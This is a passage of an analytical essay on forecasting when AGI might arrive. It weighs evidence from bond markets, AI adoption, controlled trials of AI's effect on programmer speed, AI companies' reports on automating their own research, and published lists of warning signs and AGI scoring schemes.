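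The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the boom. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. It assumes that AGI would quickly raise growth, so it doesn't apply to an AGI that spreads slowly through the economy. Finally, it assumes that prices reflect what well-informed investors believe. The few who expect AGI soon may not have enough money to move the government bond market, and a bet against those bonds could lose money for years before it paid off.

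Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for the effect more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which measured bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made a boom or a catastrophe seem closer. Under the economists' model, this implies a fall in expected growth or in the perceived chance of extreme outcomes. However, there were few releases, and other news also moves bond yields.

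Share prices and corporate spending look more like bets on AGI, but they are ambiguous, because investors should pay more for AI companies whether they expect AGI or just expect AI to be a very good business. Sarma and colleagues treat the big technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast, and note that it far exceeds investment in earlier booms. For comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, received about $500 million over a decade. But the companies that spend most also make the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those claims. They may also invest because they fear that a competitor will build AGI first, which is a reason to invest even if they think AGI is only modestly probable.

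### Slow adoption and fast growth

The history of electricity suggests caution about an argument sceptics sometimes make, that more than a fifth of firms would be using AI if it were close to human ability. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share reached half only around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the decade that followed.

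Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The productivity gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the building around the flow of work. Someone who judged electric motors by factory productivity in 1900 would have badly underestimated them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that fewer than a quarter of firms would use AI today was 0.7 if AGI is less than ten years away and 0.8 if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which lowers a probability of 25% to about 23%. Slow adoption will become stronger evidence as claims about AI's abilities grow. Firms had to rebuild their factories for electric motors, but an AI that could do a remote worker's job would fit into existing offices. If companies said they were selling such a system cheaply and few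 firms bought it for years, the most likely explanation would be that it couldn't do the job.

Fast revenue growth is weak evidence that AGI is near, because a narrow tool can sell extremely well if enough people need it. Google earned about $198 billion from its search business in 2024, and a search engine is nowhere near AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $135 billion, if press reports are right. That much revenue would be unsurprising whether AGI is near or far.

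A large enough figure would be different. World output is around $100 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how narrow tools could bring in a tenth of it. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in

ln(10,000/135) / ln(3) ≈ 3.9 years

Revenue follows capability with a delay, however, so AGI could exist before the companies earned anything like that much.

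## Measuring how much AI speeds up work, including AI research

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear in the daily work of researchers and engineers well before it appears in revenue. The usual measure is uplift, which compares how long a task takes with AI to how long it would have taken without it. Nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so one of the two times is always an estimate.

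Many forecasters care more about uplift in AI research than in any other work. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Unlike test scores, which measure the progress AI has already made, uplift in research can show that the pace is about to change. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend assumes that researchers will keep working at about the same speed as before. If AI makes them twice as fast, the forecast will be too slow, and the better AI they build might speed them up further.

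### METR's trials

The most direct way to estimate how long work would have taken without AI is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR did this with 16 programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers worked on large open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had an average of five years' experience with their own project.

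Each programmer listed real work the project needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid participants $150 an hour. Most recorded their screens, and all reported how long each task took, including any changes reviewers asked for.

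The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

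The programmers thought AI had given them an uplift of 1/0.80, or 1.25, but their actual uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general. This is a problem for every survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

In the recordings, programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They think the programmers' expertise did too, because AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects the speed of someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar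 code.

A trial at Google had found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Assigning everyone the same task makes the times easy to compare, but engineers probably know an assigned task less well than METR's programmers knew their own projects, which leaves more room for AI to help.

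METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to take part. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

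Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts nine of them to nine hours each and the last to one hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, an 18% saving. If she keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer of them might agree to take part.

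### What programmers produce

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. Merged pull requests are code changes that a programmer submits for review and the company then adopts. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

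Not all of this was due to AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a main estimate of 1.46. Most of that gain came gradually as people used the tools more, which is hard to interpret because developers who produce more also tend to use more AI. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

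They treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company studied put no limit on spending for AI tools and encouraged experiments. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI did poorly on large, mature projects.

Pull requests are unfinished work that somebody has to check. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not collapse, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

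In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the work, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same period would have been less reliable, because many of those developers may be using AI privately.

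| Output per developer | Increase with all generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. Before a release, people must also review code, combine it and decide what to publish, and AI has sped up these steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight at some stage, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would multiply that stage's output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

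They also found more new apps in several of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no rise in the total use of new apps. People may need time to discover good apps, or the additional apps may not be very good. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which includes most of the code used to develop AI. If releases now contain more improvements than they used to, the 30% is also too low.

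### From faster coding to faster progress

The same logic applies to a research team. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of its time and AI makes coding five times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The work now takes

0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68

of the original time, so the team is 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as fast. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If AI made coding ten times faster instead of five, the team would gain only another 6%. Even with instant coding it could not be more than 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast.

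This assumes that researchers do the same work as before and finish it earlier. In practice they will shift towards tasks that now take less time, for instance by trying five versions of an idea instead of one. That makes them more productive than the formula implies, but not five times as productive, since the fifth version is usually less useful than the first.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor either. In the worked example in the hardware section, better methods multiplied effective compute by three each year and additional physical compute multiplied it by five. If researchers who are 1.47 times as fast improve methods 1.47 times as fast, methods contribute a factor of 3^1.47, or about 5, each year. Effective compute then grows 25-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is only

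ln(25) / ln(15) ≈ 1.19

times as fast. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. The required uplift for researchers could be higher still, because they also need compute for their experiments.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies publish figures about their own use of AI, but few of these estimate how much it speeds up work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. The rest includes code that other programs generated automatically, so people wrote less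 than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted figures of 90% or more, which include experimental code and small scripts that never reach the main codebase.

Outsiders can check such claims only roughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covers. That figure is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no trace. A company's public code may also differ from its private code.

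A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean that AI makes programmers much more productive. A study in *Science* found that AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

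Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the study of GitHub developers, for example, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only a 1.3-fold increase in releases.

Only one of its figures directly compares work with and without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate their uplift. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor as METR's programmers, 1.5, the true figure would be about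 2.7. But Anthropic's staff had far better tools and much more practice with them, so their error could be smaller or larger.

| Estimate | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI | 0.84 |
| METR, late 2025, returning programmers | The same, with many tasks held back | 1.22 |
| METR, late 2025, new programmers | The same, with many tasks held back | 1.04 |
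| He and colleagues, pull requests | Own earlier output and that of colleagues | 1.46 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | Similar developers a year earlier | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's research staff, output | What they think they would have produced without AI | 4 |
| Anthropic, lines of code | The company's engineers in 2024 | 8 |

The highest estimates come from the least careful comparisons. They may still be right, because Anthropic's staff had newer models than the people in the trials and probably use AI more skilfully than almost anyone.

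In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's role in the company's research and development on a scale Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

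The index measures who does the work, and it can't be converted into a speedup. If the AI-led 26% took no human time and the rest went no faster than before, Anthropic's staff would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. They would be faster still if AI also helped with the rest, as it probably does. But they would be no faster if the 26% was extra work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic says some of Claude's work is like this. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

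Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. No standard method exists for such ratings, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But if Anthropic used the same method throughout, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to come only from how the work was rated.

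### What progress would have been without AI

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving as a result. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That is compatible with what its staff say about their own work. In the example above, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If staff really produced 2.7 times as much, the gain would be too small, and even a real fourfold gain would be enough only if nearly all of it went into better methods.

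Detecting such a doubling requires knowing how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. The simplest approach is to extend the earlier trend and check whether progress has been faster. METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index has recently risen almost twice as fast as before, which would nearly count as a doubling by this test. But Anthropic has also gained compute, money and staff, which would have sped up progress even without AI's help.

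A forecaster can also build the estimate from uplift on particular tasks, then adjust for the share of research time those tasks take up and for the role of compute. This separates AI's contribution from that of bigger budgets, but an error at any step carries through to the result. For the same researchers, starting from an uplift of 1.2 leads to very different conclusions than starting from 4.

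The best evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company. Hardly anyone there would agree to work without AI for months, but the company could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Comparing the teams would show how much more the new model speeds up work than the previous one does, which matters more for forecasting than a comparison with no AI. However, a few weeks is too short for the research to produce better models. The teams also share code and ideas, so those with the old model would benefit from the new one too.

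### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The strongest claims about uplift concern a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research again. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this "is starting to happen across the industry". He evidently takes the prospect seriously, since the same essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

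AI can speed up research without setting off such a loop. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability makes research s times as fast, and that the next doubling takes k times as much work because the easier improvements have already been made. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × k/s

If a doubling has taken 12 months, k is 1.3 and s is 1.5, the next one takes 10.4 months and each later one is shorter. If s is 1.2 instead, the next one takes 13 months. In the second case AI still helps, but progress slows unless companies keep adding compute and people, as they have until now.

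Nobody has measured s for AI research. Ramez Naam's estimate that progress on real work at OpenAI lags behind the benchmarks suggests that s is low, as do the weak links that Demirer and colleagues found. If AI speeds up only some of the work, s falls towards 1 as the remaining work takes up a growing share of the time.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from routine work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this. Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, because each researcher will be able to direct far more work. But by Amdahl's law, if choosing directions made up 5% of the original work and humans still did it, the total speedup could not exceed twentyfold. This gain would be one-off rather than compounding, but it could still bring AGI forward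 by years, so forecasters shouldn't dismiss it just because it has a limit.

The loop can continue only if AI also takes over the judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and in 64% when it came from the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but is still far from matching their best choices.

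In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

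People may also automate some of the remaining steps sooner than the studies of weak links suggest. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, so the company now has Claude check every change. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI likewise rose from about 19% to 84%. If companies keep automating each bottleneck as it appears, a 2026 estimate of weak links will soon be out of date.

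Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend entirely on how much compute was available and how efficiently AI systems used it. Barnett found that about half of 36 important innovations needed no more than eight chips to develop, which suggests that AI researchers could achieve a lot with existing machines. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods show their full advantage only in large training runs, which even a million automated researchers would have to wait for, just as people do.

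## Lists of warning signs written in advance

Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and people still disagree about what this implies about AGI. To limit such disputes, some writers have listed in advance the signs they would expect to see if AGI were near. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no such sign would ever settle the matter.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. 75% of students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care, because they didn't want to be the one who panicked.

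In Yudkowsky's view, seeing smoke under a door tells people more about whether there is a fire than hearing an alarm does. But an alarm lets them leave without looking foolish, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI before it arrived, but that none would work like a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what a sign meant. When a program won at chess or Go, for instance, they could conclude that the game was easier than it had seemed.

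He also used historical cases to show that even leading experts don't see a breakthrough coming. One, which Byrnes also used, is Wilbur Wright's guess of fifty years when flight was only two years away. Another is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and who achieved one three years later. (Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has no citation.)

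These cases are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky picked experts who turned out to be wrong and did not count those who said "fifty years" and were right. Someone who is 90% confident should also be wrong one time in ten. A commenter on the essay made a similar point with a twenty-sided die. If you keep rolling until you get a 1, the expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that ends it. In the same way, someone who gives an invention a 2% chance every year expects to wait fifty years, but has a

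1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

chance of seeing it within two.

Some experts expected the chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved in the immediate future. Yudkowsky answers that people at the time can't tell which expert to believe. But Roosevelt set up a committee that autumn without waiting for physicists to agree, so governments can start preparing without a fire alarm.

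Two of Yudkowsky's other arguments hold up better. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, so it matters little that an average researcher can't see how to build AGI. Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Experts would therefore say "I don't see how to do it" both two years and fifty years before AGI. The statement is weak evidence either way, which is a reason for wide uncertainty rather than short timelines.

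His prediction that people would keep disagreeing has held so far. But he also expected them to feel foolish calling AGI imminent until it was very near, and the heads of AI companies now call it imminent in public. Either the embarrassment faded for other reasons or AGI is very near, and the essay gives no way to tell which.

The most useful part of the essay may be a question Yudkowsky put to a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring between 50% and 60%. The second prediction seems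 to have held for the two years but not much longer, since programs passed 90% in 2019.

Yudkowsky took the hesitation as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress. Commenters suggested routinely asking researchers what their personal fire alarms are and how much warning each would give. Another commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so a group that agreed on a sign beforehand might respond to it.

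### Milestones that unlock others

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that should come well before AGI, named after the birds coal miners once used to detect bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists his candidates as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and systems that answer complex queries in conversation. Chatbots have since achieved the last of these. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen, so whether the second has been achieved depends on what "fully" means. A forum reply, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that these achievements might not come long enough before AGI to be useful warnings.

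*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Organisers first collect milestones by asking experts about what they know well, for example asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of their own methods and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The warning signs, or canaries, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and those that are the only route to something important.

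They illustrated the method with interviews in which 25 experts, from fields such as computer science and neuroscience, had described what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. The map gave three candidates:

- **Separable representations.** The system breaks what it perceives into distinct parts that it can recombine. This should unlock grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
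- **Flexible memory.** The system stores knowledge and reuses it. This should unlock continual learning and the revision of old conclusions.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system reasons about things that it cannot see in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

The first candidate was a poor warning sign. AI systems now write grammatical text and solve research-level mathematics problems, abilities that come after separable representations on the map. Either the models developed these representations and no one gave a warning, or they reached the same abilities by another route. A milestone inside a system is much harder to observe than a test score, so people can easily notice its consequences first.

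Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves rather than having the experts do it, and they call it far from definitive. A newly discovered arrow can change which milestones count as canaries. They also point out that a good map could help developers progress faster.

### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

Steve Newman, who co-created the program that became Google Docs, wrote a more practical list in early 2025. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he found plausible, then looked for differences between them that the public could see.

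In the slow scenario, AI gets better at self-contained problems with clear answers, but these make up only part of most jobs, and by 2035 society has not changed drastically. In the fast scenario, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. Even in that scenario, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. There had been one major breakthrough in the two years from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3, and he thought AGI needed several more, so he allowed at least twice as long for those.

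| Indicator | Slow scenario | Fast scenario | Observed by late 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning tests | Scores rise, but abilities are hit-and-miss | Scores become clearly superhuman | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | Fast, weakly |
| Length of tasks | Tasks of more than a few hours stay very hard | Several hours, then longer | About a working week on METR's tests | Fast |
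| Data-centre spending | Growth may pause | Keeps growing geometrically | Four companies planned 77% more for 2026 than for 2025 | Fast, weakly |
| Work without clear right answers | Little progress | Training methods extend to it | 41% of freelance projects completed, but METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful | Unclear |
| Long tasks in real use | Agents mostly disappoint | Users hand over longer and longer tasks | People stepped in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed | Unclear |
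| Adoption | Uneven and slowed by inertia | Spreads well beyond early adopters | Just over 21% of US firms use AI, and 40% of large firms are scaling up agents | Unclear |
| Larger models | Modest gains | A broad leap like GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Epoch AI's index rose 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but how much came from size is unknown | Unclear |
| AI research | AI makes researchers about twice as fast | AI produces most of the innovation | Anthropic's staff estimate a fourfold gain in output, but the company found no sustained doubling of progress | Unclear |
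| Breakthroughs | One every few years | At least one a year | Newman gave no test for what counts | Unclear |
| Mistakes and trickery | Systems remain easy to fool | Systems become robust | Newman named no measure | Unclear |

Newman wrote that on a fast path there should be major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The table doesn't show that much progress, but the slow scenario hasn't come true either, since models have made rapid progress on tasks that take people much longer than a few hours.

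Newman meant the slow scenario as a lower limit, so he would have expected faster progress. Most forecasters expect something between his two extremes. A result that rules out the slowest path may be just as likely on a moderate path as on the fast one, in which case it is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

The three results that favour the fast scenario are the easiest to measure. Two come from tests with checkable answers, and Newman expected impressive test scores even in the slow scenario. The third, spending, would also grow if AI were just a very good business. Low adoption is only weak evidence for the slow scenario, because Newman accepted that regulation and entrenched interests might hold adoption back even on a fast path. The unclear rows cover the evidence that would best distinguish the scenarios.

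### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest two developments that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects unaided, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The first sign may appear soon. If the best models could complete 40-hour tasks in September 2026, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will be able to complete tasks of two working weeks around the start of 2027. This estimate uses a 50% success rate. Models' horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate, so requiring that would move the date to the second half of 2027. Real projects are also messier than METR's tests, which could delay it further.

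Whether AI has met the second condition depends on the meaning of "substantially automated". By Anthropic's ratings, AI does at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the company's research, leads 26% of it and does none of it alone. The condition is therefore met if the phrase means doing large parts of the task, about halfway to being met if it means leading the research, and no closer to being met if it means working alone. Other companies may be further ahead or behind.

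Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They say thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their importance when AI crosses them. This is close to Yudkowsky's position. These problems are a good reason for governments not to commit to a particular law years ahead, but forecasters can still make the much smaller commitment to change a probability.

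Indicators also go out of date quickly. The RAND review's list puts early 2026 models well below experts on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But the same review reports elsewhere that a Google model scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by February, and FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated by September.

### AGI as a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its cognitive abilities. It scores AI systems on ten domains of ability drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of nearly all major IQ tests. Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

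The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. If the score measured progress toward AGI and kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

But the whole gain came from seven of the ten domains. The other three, which cover speed and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, did not improve. Both models scored zero on memory storage, and if that score stays at zero, the total could climb to 90% and stay there. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain.

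The total also assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that people with an extreme deficit in one ability are usually impaired in general. It varies how much weak domains count, using an exponent p:

score = (average of xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the score in each domain, from 0 to 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a smaller p gives weak domains more influence. Applied to the published domain scores, it gives:

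| Way of combining the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| p close to 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 0% |

The same test results can therefore show rapid progress or none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader criticism that an established theory fixes the domains, but the scorers decide how to weight them, adapt human tests for machines and add up the results. The definition also leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted.

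Even a score of 100% would not satisfy every definition of AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten domains leave out six physical or sensory domains in the human model, which cover abilities such as touch and bodily movement. The ten domains therefore suit a definition based on cognitive work, but not one that also includes physical work such as plumbing.

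The separate domain scores are more useful than the total. The zero for memory storage matches Cremer and Whittlestone's flexible memory and the continuous learning that Newman thought AGI would probably need. All three lists reflect well-known weaknesses of language models, so they aren't independent. Still, a clear improvement in learning from experience would be more informative than another ten points in domains where models are already strong.

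### What makes an item useful

People must be able to agree afterwards on whether a warning sign appeared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly want forecasting targets to be well specified and possible to check without ambiguity. "Unexpected breakthroughs emerge" is too vague to meet this standard, and so is "substantially automated" until somebody chooses a level on a scale.

Each item also needs a deadline, because almost any achievement short of AGI will happen eventually, whether AGI is near or far. Neither of RAND's triggers has one. If AI first completed multiweek software projects in 2027, that would be evidence for a short timeline, but the same achievement in 2040 would be evidence of slow progress.

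The easier something is to measure, the easier it is for developers to optimize for it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Testers can make such tuning harder by keeping their tasks secret, replacing them often and testing the version that customers use.

Finally, a warning sign has to be more likely if AGI is near than if it is far. The panel's prediction about Winograd schemas specified a date and was easy to measure, but programs passed that mark in 2019 and AGI has not arrived in the seven years since.

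An item on continuous learning could do better on all four counts. Newman's example was an AI that gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. A testable version might be that, by the end of 2027, a publicly available model improves as much over 500 attempts at an unfamiliar job as a new employee would. Its developer must not retrain it during the attempts, and an independent tester must keep the choice of job secret.

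Suppose a forecaster thinks a warning sign on her list has a 50% chance of appearing if AGI is less than ten years away and a 20% chance if AGI is further off. If she starts with a 25% probability that AGI is less than ten years away, seeing the sign would raise that probability to about 45%, and not seeing it would lower it to about 17%. Other forecasters may prefer different numbers, but they should write them down before they know whether the sign has appeared.

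## Models that combine several indicators into one forecast

A forecaster with numbers for a dozen indicators still has to combine them, and many of the indicators have the same causes. To build a model, she has to state how they relate to each other. Cotra did this for compute in her biological anchors model. Other models start from how long people have been trying to build AGI, AI's effect on research, the progress of coding tools, or a list of conditions that must all be met.

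### How long people have been trying

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what probability someone should assign to AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year, this hypothetical person learns only how much work has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson called the resulting probability a semi-informative prior. It is based on the history of other technologies and does not account for how capable AI has become.

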